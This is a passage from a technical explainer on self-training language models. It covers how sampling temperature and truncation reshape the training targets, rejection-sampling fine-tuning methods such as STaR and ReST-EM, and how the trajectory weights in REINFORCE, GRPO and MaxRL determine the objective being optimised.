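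They support this by splitting the training loss at a position into parts. Let S be the set of tokens that survive truncation, K the total probability that the model in training gives to S, and p_S its distribution within S. With training temperature T, the loss is

−log K + (1 − T) · H(p_S) + T · KL(q ‖ p_S,T) + a constant.

H is the Rényi entropy of order 1/T, KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, and p_S,T is p_S after rescaling at temperature T.

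- **−log K** falls as probability moves out of the tail and into S. It reaches zero only when the tail is empty, which no finite logits can achieve, so the downward push on the tail never quite stops.
- **(1 − T) · H(p_S)** has a negative coefficient when T is above 1, so the loss falls as the surviving tokens become more even. When T is below 1, the loss falls as they become less even.
- **T · KL(q ‖ p_S,T)** is zero at the start and grows if the model abandons the original's relative preferences within S.

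In the function-body example, the loss falls from 1.203 to 1.068 as the model moves from p to q. The first term lowers it by 0.105 and the second by 0.045, while the third raises it by 0.015. With T = 1 and no truncation, the first two terms vanish and the third starts at its minimum. This is the plain self-training described in the previous section, where the updates have no average direction.

Top-p truncation lets one setting treat locks and forks differently, because it keeps few tokens at locks, where the distribution is sharp, and many at forks, where it is flat. The headline runs used temperature 1.6, top-p 0.8 and top-k 20. Suppose the right token has probability 0.99 before temperature is applied, and ten rivals share the rest equally. Only the right token survives truncation, and training pushes its probability toward 1. If it starts at 0.95 instead, three rivals survive with it,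 and training lowers its probability toward 0.90. At these settings, training therefore strengthens only the sharpest locks and loosens the others.

Zhang and colleagues illustrate the mechanism with a simulation in which a successful path passes through one fork and three locks. Training raises the best success rate from 8.3%, reached at temperature 0.64, to 13.8%, reached at temperature 2.09. It also raises the probability of the right token at each lock from 0.75 to 0.948. However, the simulation samples its training data at temperature 0.9 with top-p 0.85. At the headline settings, the target probability for that token would be below 0.6, so training would weaken the simulated locks.

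Measurements on Qwen3-30B-Instruct are better evidence. After training, the model's most likely tokens held more of the total probability, which means a lighter tail. When the temperature was raised, truncation also kept more tokens than it did in the original model. Both results fit the explanation, but both are pooled across positions, so they don't show that locks and forks changed differently.

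### Training on unusable programs

Zhang and colleagues also tried to make the method fail by sampling from Qwen3-30B-Instruct at temperature 2.0 with no truncation. About 62% of the outputs contained no extractable code. One began with twelve lines of reasonable Python and then broke down into fragments of several languages. The final training loss was 11.29, equivalent to guessing uniformly among about 80,000 tokens.

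The model trained on this text scored 48.1% on pass@1 and 64.0% on pass@5, which is 5.7 and 10.5 points above the original model. These scores somewhat overstate the improvement because they are the best from 100 combinations of checkpoint and test temperature, all scored on the same 131 problems. Still, 62 of the 100 combinations beat the original, and the good ones were next to each other. The gain depended on truncation at test time and disappeared when the test temperature reached 1.3.

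The stress test makes it unlikely that the method works mainly by imitating good programs, but it also creates a problem for the theory. Without truncation, a model that fits its training distribution perfectly has the same distribution as the original model at temperature 2.0. Sampling from it at 0.9 is then the same as sampling from the original at 2.0 × 0.9 = 1.8. According to the paper's appendix, decoding alone could match training in this special case. Yet the best result from decoding alone was 43.5%. Either the sweep missed a good setting near 1.8, or the trained model didn't fit its targets and the gain came partly from something the theory leaves out.

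Another sweep partly supports the temperature rule. In shorter runs without truncation, the product of training and test temperatures explained about 75% of the variation in pass@1. The best scores came near a product of 1.2, compared with 1.8 in the stress test. The highest score among the shorter runs was 49.7%, reached with truncation at training temperature 2.0, test temperature 1.1 and top-k 10.

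### What would count against the explanation

In theory, a perfectly trained model would have distribution q at every position, and q can be computed from the original model. To test the theory, a decoder could apply the training settings to the original model's probabilities, rescale them, and then apply the test settings. If this two-stage decoder matched the trained model, the result would support the account of locks and forks, but it would also show that the training was unnecessary. If the decoder fell far short, the reshaping of individual positions could not explain the gain. The published comparison doesn't settle this because it applied only one temperature and one truncation rule at a time.

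Finding that locks and forks, measured separately, change in the same way would also count against the explanation. Researchers could label them by entropy, as *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models* (2026) does in studying a different method. It scales the entropy of the leading tokens, then labels a position a lock if the result is 0.20 or below and a fork if it is 0.60 or above.

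Finally, under this explanation, training on samples drawn at temperature 1 without truncation should give no average gain. Light, Cui and colleagues (2026) ran the method at those settings as a baseline in *Shockingly Simple Self-retrospection Improves Agentic Models Without RL*. Their model, Qwen3.5-4B, fixes faults in real software repositories by reading files, editing them and running commands. After training on its own ungraded attempts, it solved 47.0% of SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 such tasks, up from 44.2%. Reinforcement learning with test results reached 48.0%.

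A gain of 2.8 points is about 14 tasks, so chance could account for some of it. Two things besides the sampling settings also guided the training. Light and colleagues used test results to choose tasks that the model sometimes solved and sometimes failed in three attempts, though they did not grade the attempts used for training. The training text also included end-of-turn tokens added by the surrounding software, not sampled by the model. The result is a reason to doubt that gains from ungraded samples come only from altered sampling, but it doesn't identify another source.

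### Results outside competition programming

In *Self-Verified Distillation*, Lee and Liang (2026) trained Qwen3-4B on its own solutions, sampled at temperature 0.8 with top-p 0.95, as a comparison for a method that filters them. They removed incomplete reasoning and solutions with no final answer, but did not otherwise filter the samples. The trained model did worse than the original at programming on both LiveCodeBench versions. It improved slightly at mathematics, from 59.3% to 62.3% on the 2026 AIME, an American invitational contest, and from 39.3% to 41.0% on a Harvard-MIT tournament.

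Training on samples drawn at a temperature below 1 pushes the model toward outputs that were already likely, which may explain why programming performance fell. But the Llama model in the Apple experiments was trained on samples drawn at 0.8 too, and it improved. Lee and Liang also used a peak learning rate four times as high. Their result shows that the method can fail on the task where it first succeeded, but it doesn't show which difference was responsible.

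The Apple models were trained only on programming, and the effect on their scores for other tasks depended on their size. The two 30-billion-parameter models stayed within about two points of their earlier scores on mathematics, general knowledge, and writing and understanding code. Qwen3-4B-Instruct's score fell from 61.3% to 55.0% on the 2024 AIME and from 47.5% to 31.7% on writing shell commands. Training had evidently changed the form of Llama's answers as well as the token probabilities within them. It often wrote a block of code and never stated a number, so its AIME score fell from 4.7% to 0.3%.

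Simple self-distillation is easy to confuse with methods in which the model imitates a copy of itself that has seen a correct solution. In *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?*, Adhinarta, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested one of these methods on programming problems kept out of training and found no improvement.

### Why plain self-training failed and this did not

The OLMo-2 models discussed in the previous section lost accuracy after training on their own text, while all six Apple models gained accuracy. The two experiments differ in at least three ways.

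First, the models differed. OLMo-2 was a base model that had only learned to continue text, while the Apple models had already gone through post-training, in which a model learns to follow instructions or reason at length. The Apple models could solve many of the problems, so they had some ability that a change in probabilities could bring out.

The prompts also differed. OLMo-2 continued short prefixes of general text or generated text without a prompt, while the Apple models attempted programming problems similar to those in the test. Even a poor attempt at a contest problem trains the model at positions that matter for the next problem, whereas a random web page mostly does not.

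The third difference is the sampling. Gupte and colleagues used plain sampling, which gave no average push to counter the accumulating noise, while the Apple recipe did have such a push. But altered sampling alone is not enough, because GPT-2's output lost questions and subordinate clauses when it trained on truncated samples at temperature 0.9. Combining altered sampling with post-training and task prompts is not enough either, since Lee and Liang used all three and their model still lost accuracy on programming. None of these experiments changes one factor while holding the others fixed.

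Some of the disagreement may come from the measurements. Training a model to avoid unlikely tokens should worsen its perplexity on human text, which sometimes uses unlikely words, even if the programs it writes improve. The number of rounds also matters. The Apple experiments did one round of sampling, from the original model. Repeating the function-body example with the same settings would bring "for", "if" and "while" ever closer to equally likely, regardless of which works best. At a temperature below 1, repetition would instead leave only "for". Training on ungraded samples doesn't reveal when the model is most useful, so someone has to measure accuracy to decide when to stop.

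### Choosing settings when an answer check will grade the samples

With an answer check, the purpose of sampling is to find at least one correct trajectory for each problem, because a problem without one contributes nothing to training on correct answers. For a problem with solve rate p, the chance of getting one from N samples is 1 − (1 − p)^N, called pass@N or coverage. Reaching 95% coverage takes 5 samples at a solve rate of 0.5, 59 at 0.05, and 598 at 0.005. Those 598 samples would yield about three correct trajectories on the hardest of these problems, but about 299 on the easiest, most of them redundant. It is therefore more efficient to stop sampling a problem once it has a few correct trajectories and use the remaining samples on the others.

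Raising the temperature increases p for some problems and decreases it for others. Suppose a solution begins with a choice between a common approach (probability 0.95) and a rare one (0.05). It then has fifty positions where the right token has probability 0.999 and a wrong token has 0.001, and any wrong token makes the answer wrong. The table compares a problem that the common approach solves with one that only the rare approach solves.

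| Temperature | Solve rate, common approach right | Solve rate, rare approach right | Coverage of the rare case, 16 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.98 | 0.015 | 0.21 |
| 1.0 | 0.90 | 0.048 | 0.54 |
| 1.2 | 0.79 | 0.068 | 0.67 |
| 1.5 | 0.53 | 0.075 | 0.71 |
| 2.0 | 0.17 | 0.039 | 0.47 |

The lowest temperature in the table is best for a single answer, and 1.5 is best for finding the rare solution. Truncation can help with both. At temperature 1.5, top-p 0.9 removes the wrong token at all fifty later positions and keeps both approaches, which raises the rare case's solve rate to 0.12 and its coverage to 0.88. At temperature 1.0, the same threshold removes the rare approach, so it can't be found however many samples are drawn.

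Real models may be less sensitive to temperature than this example. In the Apple sweep, changing the temperature changed Qwen3-30B-Instruct's pass@1 by only 2.2 points. A small trial that measures both average accuracy and coverage on the hard problems at several temperatures would show how much the choice matters for a particular model.

Even when the answers pass the check, training on samples drawn at a high temperature also teaches the model the sampler's quirks, because the accepted trajectories come from the sampler's distribution, not the model's own. In the example, a harmless odd token with probability 0.001 at temperature 1 appears about ten times as often at 1.5. Trajectories containing it can still pass, and the update toward it is large because the model assigns it a low probability. Weighting each trajectory by π(y)/q(y), its probability under the model divided by its probability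 under the sampler, would correct for this in principle, but the ratios multiply across tokens. A ratio of 0.99 per token comes to about 0.00004 over a thousand tokens, so a few trajectories would dominate the update.

The strictness of the check affects how many samples are worth drawing. Lee and Liang drew 1, 4 or 8 solutions per problem and had the model judge them, keeping only those that passed all of 1, 3 or 5 repeated judgements at each of three stages. With one solution per problem, the strictest check left few to train on, and the AIME gain fell from 4.4 points to 1.0. With eight solutions, the strictest check gave the best result, a gain of 10.0 points, while the loosest gave only 1.7. AIME is a short exam and these figures vary a good deal, but eight solutions with the strictest check also scored highest on the Harvard-MIT tournament.

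## Keeping only the trajectories that reach the correct answer

The simplest way to use an answer check is to filter the trajectories and train the model only on those that pass. This method is called rejection-sampling fine-tuning when it is applied to a language model's sampled solutions.

Filtering can determine whether training helps or harms. In *daVinci-Agency* (2026), the open-weight model GLM-4.6 averaged 0.421 across five scores after training on 1,181 of its own trajectories that had been filtered. After training on the same number of unfiltered ones, it averaged 0.205, well below where it started. The filter selected for general quality, which is broader than checking the final answer.

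### The procedure

1. **Gather problems with known answers** and set some aside for validation.
2. **Sample solutions** to each problem from the current model. Most recipes draw somewhere between a handful and two hundred per problem, at a temperature of about 0.7 to 1.
3. **Check the final answers.** Discard solutions that fail, including those that reach the length limit before finishing.
4. **Thin out the rest.** Remove near-duplicates and keep at most a fixed number per problem, such as two or ten.
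5. **Fine-tune** on the remaining solutions with the ordinary loss, computed on the solution and not on the problem statement. Start from either the original model or the latest one.
6. **Repeat** from step 2 with the new model until accuracy on the validation problems stops rising.

Small omissions can spoil the result. Chaudhry (2026), in *Is it RL or Data?*, at first left the token that ends a solution out of the loss, and the share of validation answers that reached the length limit then rose to 36%.

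### STaR

Zelikman and colleagues published STaR, short for Self-Taught Reasoner, in 2022. Researchers already knew that models often answer better when they write out their reasoning first, but few datasets contained written reasoning to train on. STaR needed only about ten worked examples and a large set of questions with answers.

The model was GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters. In each round, its prompt contained the worked examples followed by a question, and it generated one solution by choosing the most likely token at each step. Solutions that reached the right answer went into the training set.

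Zelikman and colleagues gave GPT-J each question it got wrong a second time, with the correct answer marked in the prompt. They call this rationalization. In one of the worked examples for this step, the question is where grapes go just before checkout, the marked answer is "grocery cart", and the reasoning is that the answer should be a place that holds groceries. If the second attempt reached the right answer, they added it to the training set without the hint. They then fine-tuned the original GPT-J on the combined set and used the resulting model to start the next round.

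| Method | CommonsenseQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-J with worked examples in the prompt | 36.6% | 3.1% |
| GPT-J fine-tuned on answers alone | 60.0% | 5.8% |
| STaR without rationalization | 68.8% | 10.1% |
| STaR with rationalization | 72.5% | 10.7% |
| GPT-3 fine-tuned on answers alone | 73.0% | not given |

CommonsenseQA is a set of five-option questions about everyday situations, and GSM8K is a set of grade-school math word problems. On CommonsenseQA, STaR brought GPT-J almost level with GPT-3, which is about 30 times larger. In a small trial using questions that GPT-J answered correctly both with and without STaR training, crowdworkers tended to prefer the STaR-trained model's reasoning.

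The third task was adding numbers of up to five digits. STaR reached 89.5% accuracy after 16 rounds, compared with 76.3% for a model trained on 10,000 sums without reasoning. Rationalization was especially useful on this task. One round of it raised accuracy on two-digit sums from under 1% to 32%, and the model went on to learn several lengths at once. Without it, the model made little progress on each length until it was good at the next shorter one. On GSM8K, by contrast, rationalization supplied solutions to only 0.5% of the training problems.

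Later researchers often left rationalization out. Singh and colleagues found in early trials that it produced many more solutions with the right answer but wrong reasoning. Koh, Oh and colleagues (2025) switched it off for mathematics in *AdaSTaR* because it lowered accuracy.

STaR also needs a model that already succeeds some of the time. GPT-2 was too weak to get started, even on addition. Questions with only two possible answers are a separate problem, because half of all guesses pass the check. Zelikman and colleagues tried raising the temperature to 0.5 or 0.7 to find more correct solutions, but this also let in more bad reasoning. On addition, the written steps became nonsensical and accuracy stopped improving. Later methods sample at 0.7 and above without this problem, though they use stronger models.

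### Rejection-sampling fine-tuning

In *Scaling Relationship on Learning Mathematical Reasoning with Large Language Models*, Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2023) replaced STaR's single attempt and hint with many attempts at each question. They first fine-tuned LLaMA models on the 7,473 human-written solutions in GSM8K's training set. They then sampled 100 solutions to every training question from each model at a temperature of 0.7.

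The researchers discarded solutions with a wrong answer or faulty arithmetic. They kept one of the remaining solutions for each distinct list of equations, counting 3 + 4 = 7 and 4 + 3 = 7 as different. They then added these to the human-written solutions and trained the original pre-trained model on the combined set. They ran this procedure only once.

| Model | Human solutions only | Own solutions added | Correct per question, out of 100 | Distinct per question |
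|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 35.9% | 41.7% | 53.3 | 5.25 |
| LLaMA2-7B | 41.6% | 47.5% | 60.8 | 5.19 |
| LLaMA-13B | 43.0% | 49.1% | 62.5 | 5.26 |
| LLaMA2-13B | 50.0% | 54.8% | 71.6 | 5.29 |
| LLaMA-33B | 54.6% | 54.5% | 88.7 | 2.78 |

The largest model produced the most correct solutions but gained nothing from them. Yuan and colleagues think it had memorised the human-written solutions, so its 89 correct attempts per question contained fewer than three different calculations. Model size could also be part of the reason, because stronger models also gained less from extra data in the paper's other experiments.

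A cleaner test kept the model fixed and left the duplicates in. The training set was roughly ten times larger, but accuracy was about the same, and three of the four models tested did slightly better without the duplicates. The repeated solutions therefore increased training time with little or no improvement in accuracy.

New calculations become harder to find as sampling continues. Increasing the attempts per question from 3 to 100 raised LLaMA-7B's distinct solutions per question only from 1.44 to 5.25. Pooling solutions from four models gave 12.84 per question, and training on them brought LLaMA-7B to 49.3% accuracy. Some of those solutions came from stronger models, so this gain doesn't come from variety or self-training alone.

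### ReST-EM

ReST-EM, by Singh and colleagues, combines STaR's repeated rounds with the large number of samples used by Yuan and colleagues. EM stands for expectation-maximization, a statistical technique that alternates between two steps.

The E-step holds the model π fixed, and its target is q, the distribution of accepted solutions described earlier. This distribution is proportional to π · r, where r is 1 for a correct solution and 0 for a wrong one. Suppose a model writes the sound bakery solution with probability 0.3, the unfinished one with 0.5 and the lucky one with 0.2. Then q gives them probabilities of 0.6, 0 and 0.4, which removes the wrong solution and preserves the relative odds of the two correct ones.

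The M-step fine-tunes the model on the solutions that passed, maximising the average log-probability of solutions drawn from q. If both steps are exact, each round raises a lower bound on the logarithm of the solve rate or leaves it unchanged.

Singh and colleagues applied this to PaLM 2, a family of Google models. They sampled 32 solutions for each of 7,500 competition mathematics problems from the MATH dataset, and 64 for each of 2,342 introductory programming problems from the APPS dataset. They kept at most ten correct solutions per problem.

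The larger PaLM 2 model gained 6.34 points on MATH and the smaller one 5.94. On APPS, the larger model gained 6.4 points and the smaller one 5.6. Unlike the LLaMA gains, these did not shrink as model size increased, possibly because both datasets are harder than GSM8K and even the larger model had plenty of room to improve.

On MATH, the larger model reached 41.0% after the second round and 41.9% after the third. A single round with three times as many samples reached 40.3%, so sampling from the improved model helped slightly more than drawing extra samples from the original. On APPS, nearly all of the gain came in the first round. The second round lowered accuracy on APPS and on HumanEval, a separate programming test. Accuracy on the training problems rose with every round on both datasets, which suggests overfitting, and APPS has less than a third as many training problems as MATH.

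The same study trained the model on either its own solutions or human-written ones for about 5,000 MATH questions, with one solution per question. Training on its own solutions gave higher accuracy. Singh and colleagues suggest this is because those solutions are closer to what the model would normally write.

### Restarting from the original model or continuing from the latest

STaR and ReST-EM start each round of training from the original model. Singh and colleagues compared this with continuing from the previous round's model on programming problems. Both approaches gave similar accuracy on APPS, but the restarted model did substantially better on HumanEval, which it had not trained on.

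Koh and colleagues found the opposite when they tested models on the same kind of problem the models had trained on. Continuing instead of restarting raised average accuracy across all their experiments from 73.6% to 79.0% in one version of STaR and from 67.8% to 78.8% in another, and it used less computation.

Much of that advantage comes from CLadder, a causal-reasoning dataset on which most methods scored either about 53% or above 93%. In the main experiments, restarting scored 53.4% and 53.8% on CLadder, while continuing scored 94.2% both times. On the other five datasets, continuing beat restarting by an average of about 2 points in the first version and 6 in the second.

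Continuing lets a model keep what it learned from earlier training sets, while a restarted model learns only from the current one. That would explain why continuing gives higher accuracy on the training task. Continuing also lets the model drift further from the original, which may weaken other abilities. It looks better for a model with one narrow task, but the HumanEval result favours restarting for a general model.

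*Dual-Phase LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that a model already trained on long worked solutions improved only marginally when fine-tuned further on its own accepted solutions alone. Training on both sets together worked better.

### Choosing among correct solutions

A cap on the number of solutions per problem stops easy problems from filling the dataset. There is little evidence for any particular cap. Singh and colleagues got better results with up to ten solutions per question over three rounds than with one solution per question in a single round, but this comparison changed both the cap and the number of rounds.

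A cap also requires a rule for choosing which correct solutions to keep. *Zephyrus-R1* (2026) describes models that answer questions about weather data by writing and running code. Its recipe keeps at most two solutions per question, preferring those with fewer execution errors, then fewer turns, then shorter text. A solution must also have used the tool that the question calls for, which rules out some correct guesses. Under rules like these, the model learns a style as well as an answer, because it trains only on its tidiest correct solutions.

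Jiang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Importance Weighting Can Help Large Language Models Self-Improve*, drop solutions that look unlike human-written ones. They score each solution by dividing the model's average loss on a small human-written set by its loss on that solution, and they invert the result if it is below 1. On GSM8K, the average loss on the human-written set was about 2.1, so a solution with a loss of 0.7 scores 3 and one with a loss of 4.2 scores 2. They discard the 20% of solutions with the highest scores, which removes text that is too predictable to the model as well as text that is too surprising.

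Jiang and colleagues tested this on Llama 3 8B with six datasets. The model averaged 22.1% before training, 34.0% after training on solutions that agreed with the majority answer, and 40.4% with the second filter added. They found repeated or irrelevant text, skipped steps, and reasoning that reached the answer by coincidence among the correct solutions with high scores.

It isn't clear how much of this gain would remain with an answer key. Majority votes are sometimes wrong, and solutions with higher scores were less often correct, so the second filter removed some wrong answers that checking against a key would already have removed. The score also worked better as a filter than as a fractional weight. Scaling each solution's loss by the ratio gave an average of only 34.2%.

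### Balancing easy and hard problems

Without a cap on solutions per problem, each problem supplies training examples in proportion to its solve rate. Chaudhry sampled 192 solutions to each of 100 number puzzles, split about evenly between easy, medium and hard for the model. The hard puzzles supplied 595 of the 7,961 solutions in the training set, or about 7%, and five of the 100 puzzles supplied none.

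The imbalance persists over many rounds. Koh and colleagues counted how often each problem entered training during ten rounds of STaR on a set of science questions. Among the problems that entered training, the hardest did so once or twice and the easiest 10 to 13 times. Averaged over six datasets, 91% of the problems in the most-trained quarter were still in that quarter three rounds later, and 72% of those in the least-trained quarter were still in theirs.

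One response is to spend more samples on hard problems. *Dual-Phase LLM Reasoning* describes a three-stage procedure in which harder problems receive 2, then 10, then 100 attempts.

Another approach is to choose problems of intermediate difficulty. *EmbodiedMind* (2026), on models for robots, keeps problems that the model sometimes solves, adds a controlled share of those it always solves, and drops those it never solves. *HS-STaR* (2025) also reports that problems near the edge of a model's ability are the most useful, but it trains on preferences between solutions, not just on correct ones.

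Chaudhry's results don't support this for plain filtering. Training only on the 73 puzzles that the model had solved between one and seven times in eight attempts gave 66.9% accuracy, compared with 69.6% for training on all 100. The restriction didn't help, though it may not have hurt, since running the same model on a different machine could change its score by up to 2.3 points. Within the 73 puzzles, the easier ones still supplied more solutions.

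AdaSTaR, a method from Koh and colleagues, changes the order in which the model attempts problems. The program records when it last sampled each problem and what share of those attempts succeeded. It starts each round with the problems it sampled least recently and, among those, takes the ones with the lowest success rate first. It stops sampling once it has enough correct solutions for the round.

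On its own, this rule gives a weak model too many hard problems. AdaSTaR therefore updates the records of only some of the sampled problems. Out of m problems, with a training accuracy of α, it updates the mα² with the highest priority, which are generally the hardest. With 1,000 problems and 50% accuracy, it updates 250, and the other 750 keep their old records and come up again in the next round. At 90% accuracy it updates 810, so the model gets less extra practice on easier problems as it improves.

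AdaSTaR had the highest accuracy among the self-training methods on five of six datasets and tied for first on the sixth. Its lead was between 0.5 and 2 points, which is small for scores taken at the peak of each training curve. The reduction in computation is more impressive, averaging 58.6% relative to the most accurate alternative on each dataset.

Without the adjustment for weak models, average accuracy fell from 77.8% to 68.3%, below the 75.9% of ordinary random sampling. CLadder again accounts for most of the difference. On the other five datasets, the unadjusted method averaged only 0.7 points below random sampling. Favouring hard problems also increased flawed reasoning in the accepted solutions by 9% on average, according to GPT-4o's checks of a sample of them.

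### Why the loop plateaus

Consider three problems with solve rates of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.01, and suppose the model attempts each one 32 times.

| Solve rate | Expected correct solutions | After a cap of ten | Largest possible rise in solve rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 28.8 | 10 | 0.1 |
| 0.5 | 16 | 10 | 0.5 |
| 0.01 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.99 |

Before the cap, the easiest problem supplies 64% of the training solutions, although it has the least to gain. The cap reduces its share to about half but can't create solutions to the hardest problem, which has a 72% chance of contributing nothing in a given round.

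Real datasets contain many problems at both extremes. *Beyond Rejection Sampling* (2026) reports that Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct almost always solved about 40% of the problems in a large mathematics dataset and almost never solved about 18%. As a model improves, more problems move into the first group, and a growing share of the unsolved problems are ones that sampling rarely solves. ReST-EM's largest gains came on problems that the model initially solved 25% to 75% of the time.

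Sampling more attempts per problem helps only up to a point. After 100 steps of reinforcement learning in *Steer, Don't Tell* (2026), the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model failed all 64 attempts on 197 of its training problems, and the 4-billion-parameter model did so on 628. The models may still be able to solve some of these problems, because a model that solves a problem 4.5% of the time has about a 5% chance of failing all 64 attempts.

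Training on some problems can improve the model enough to solve others it previously failed. GPT-J learned addition this way without rationalization, as learning shorter sums enabled it to solve longer ones. The loop stalls when training on the problems the model can solve no longer helps it solve the rest. On GSM8K, STaR without rationalization ended with a training set that covered only a quarter of the problems.

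Chaudhry's experiment shows that a self-training loop can stall even when the model can already solve nearly every problem. The original model, Qwen3-4B-Base, solved 98 of 100 test puzzles at least once in 64 attempts, but filtering did little to improve its accuracy when it gave its single most likely answer. That accuracy was 67.3% before training and between 65.9% and 69.6% afterwards, depending on the training puzzles. It was 70.1% after three rounds of training on the 73 selected puzzles, compared with 66.9% after one.

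Accuracy on random samples rose more, from 42.5% to between 51.2% and 54.4%. However, reinforcement learning that rewarded the model only for stating an answer properly, whether right or wrong, raised it to 60.3%. Much of the gain from filtering could therefore have come from learning to finish and to state an answer clearly.

Chaudhry also trained the model with GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method. GRPO samples a group of solutions to each problem, makes those that score above the group's average more likely, and makes the others less likely. With the same 100 puzzles and number of samples, the GRPO model reached 78.8%. The difference was greatest on hard puzzles, where the original model scored 29.0%, the filtered models no more than 29.7%, and this GRPO model 58.0%.

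The comparison covers one small model and one kind of puzzle, and the filtering had no cap to limit easy solutions. GRPO drew new samples at all 300 training steps, while the main filtering runs sampled once. Chaudhry cites two earlier studies in which filtering with samples from the latest model performed close to GRPO. The result is therefore stronger evidence against sampling once and keeping every sample that passes than against filtering in general.

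### Use in current training pipelines

Developers now commonly use filtering alongside reinforcement learning. Koh and colleagues report that DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi k1.5, two Chinese reasoning models from 2025, were both trained with a filtering stage to deal with reasoning that is too long or mixes languages. Kimi's developers also used filtering to enlarge the dataset for ordinary fine-tuning.

*Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* (2026) describes a model that interprets images and plans actions for robots. Its developers first used reinforcement learning to improve the model's reasoning, then had the improved model write four solutions to each question in a large collection. They kept solutions that passed the answer check and that another language model judged coherent and grounded in the image. They also favoured questions on which the four answers agreed. This left about a million examples.

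The developers fine-tuned the original pre-trained model, rather than the model that wrote these solutions, on the new examples and on questions that have direct answers and no reasoning. They reasoned that reinforcement learning had narrowed the first model's range of outputs and that further fine-tuning would have kept it narrow. After this single round of filtering, they trained two copies with reinforcement learning on different kinds of task and merged them. The final model averaged 65.6 on 38 benchmarks, compared with 61.2 for the strongest model of similar size, but that lead comes from the whole pipeline and doesn't show how much the filtering contributed.

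Filtering can also come before reinforcement learning. *Zephyrus-R1* describes training with filtering alone, with reinforcement learning alone, and with filtering followed by reinforcement learning. Before any of this training, the 4-billion-parameter version produced fully correct solutions that used the required tool in 31.7% of attempts, and the 27-billion-parameter version did so in 55.0%. The smaller model therefore had fewer successes to learn from but more room to improve.

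Some reports use the same name for training on another model's solutions. In *Marathoner* (2026), Kimi K3 attempted 53,000 computer tasks with each of three software agents, and Qwen3.5-9B trained on the 40,820 attempts that succeeded. This is distillation, in which a smaller model learns from a stronger one. Singh and colleagues found that the smaller PaLM 2 model learned more from the larger one's correct solutions than from its own, probably because the larger model had solved more of the problems. A gain from distillation is therefore not evidence of what a model can learn from its own successes.

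## What different trajectory weights make the model optimise

After filtering, we still have to choose how much weight each remaining trajectory gets in training. A correct solution to a problem the model solves one time in twenty could get the same weight as a correct solution to an easy problem, or many times as much. The weights determine which quantity training raises. When every answer is either right or wrong, we can work out exactly what that quantity is with a short calculation.

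### The solve rate and its logarithm

Suppose right trajectories have weight 1 and wrong ones have weight 0. The solve rate p is the sum of π(y) over all right trajectories y, so the average update on fresh samples is

E[w(y) · ∇ log π(y)] = Σ π(y) · ∇ log π(y) = Σ ∇π(y) = ∇p,

where the sums run over the right trajectories only. Over all trajectories these terms would cancel, by the score-function identity. Over the right ones, they add up to the gradient of the solve rate.

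Averaging over the right samples alone, instead of over all samples, gives a different result. Each right trajectory y makes up a share π(y)/p of the right samples, so

E[∇ log π(y) | right] = Σ (π(y)/p) · ∇ log π(y) = ∇p / p = ∇ log p.

The two-answer model from earlier answers correctly with probability 0.6, and training on a right sample raises the right answer's logit by 0.4. Wrong samples contribute nothing, so the average increase over all samples is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. The average over only the right samples is 0.4, which equals 0.24 / 0.6.

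For one problem, the two gradients differ only in size. With many problems, the update to the model's shared parameters follows the sum of the gradients, so problems with larger gradients influence it more. A method that multiplies the gradient of each problem's solve rate, ∇p, by a factor w(p) raises the average of a function h(p) whose slope is w(p). A factor of 1 raises the average solve rate, and a factor of 1/p raises the average logarithm of the solve rate.

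Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, show that several popular training methods fit this pattern. They calculate the factor as the average difference between the weight of a right sample and the weight a wrong sample would have had in its place. Weights of 1 and 0 therefore have the same average effect as weights of ½ and −½.

### REINFORCE, GRPO and MaxRL

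In its simplest form, REINFORCE (Williams, 1992) gives correct trajectories a weight of 1 and incorrect ones a weight of 0. Practitioners usually sample a group of trajectories per problem and subtract the group's fraction of correct answers, r, from every weight. This baseline preserves the average direction of the update and usually makes individual updates less noisy. GRPO subtracts the same baseline, then divides by the standard deviation of the group's grades, √(r(1 − r)). *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (Tajwar, Zeng et al., 2026) introduces MaxRL, which divides by r instead.

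| Method | Weight if right | Weight if wrong | Weights with 1 right in 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE with baseline | 1 − r | −r | 0.94 and −0.06 |
| GRPO | √((1 − r)/r) | −√(r/(1 − r)) | 3.87 and −0.26 |
| MaxRL | (1 − r)/r | −1 | 15 and −1 |

All three skip a problem when its samples are all wrong, and all three give zero weights when they are all right.

MaxRL's factor is easiest to find without the baseline. The method then averages ∇ log π over the right samples in the group and makes no update if there are none. Whenever there is at least one right sample, this average is an unbiased estimate of ∇ log p. That happens with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ, so the expected update is

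(1 − (1 − p)ᴺ) · ∇ log p = [(1 − (1 − p)ᴺ) / p] · ∇p.

Tajwar and colleagues derive the same formula from a series. The logarithm of p equals −Σ (1 − p)ᵏ/k, summed over k = 1, 2, 3 and so on, where (1 − p)ᵏ is 1 − pass@k. The gradient of log p is therefore the gradient of pass@1, plus half the gradient of pass@2, plus a third of the gradient of pass@3, and so on. REINFORCE keeps only the pass@1 term, while MaxRL keeps the first T terms. Drawing more samples per problem lets MaxRL keep more terms, and with unlimited samples it would optimise the full logarithm. Maximising log p is maximum likelihood estimation, which chooses the parameters that make the right answers most probable.

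| Method | Factor on ∇p | p = 0.9 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| GRPO | 1/√(p(1 − p)) | 3.3 | 2 | 4.6 |
| MaxRL, T = 16 | (1 − (1 − p)ᵀ)/p | 1.1 | 2 | 11.2 |
| Exact maximum likelihood | 1/p | 1.1 | 2 | 20 |

Changing the learning rate rescales a whole row, so only the ratios within a row matter. The factor for the problem at 0.05 is 1.4 times the factor for the problem at 0.9 under GRPO, 10 times under MaxRL and 18 times under exact maximum likelihood. GRPO's factor is lowest at a solve rate of 0.5 and rises again for easier problems. Tajwar and colleagues suspect that this rise is part of why models trained with GRPO on data containing many easy problems lose variety, though they did not test this in detail.

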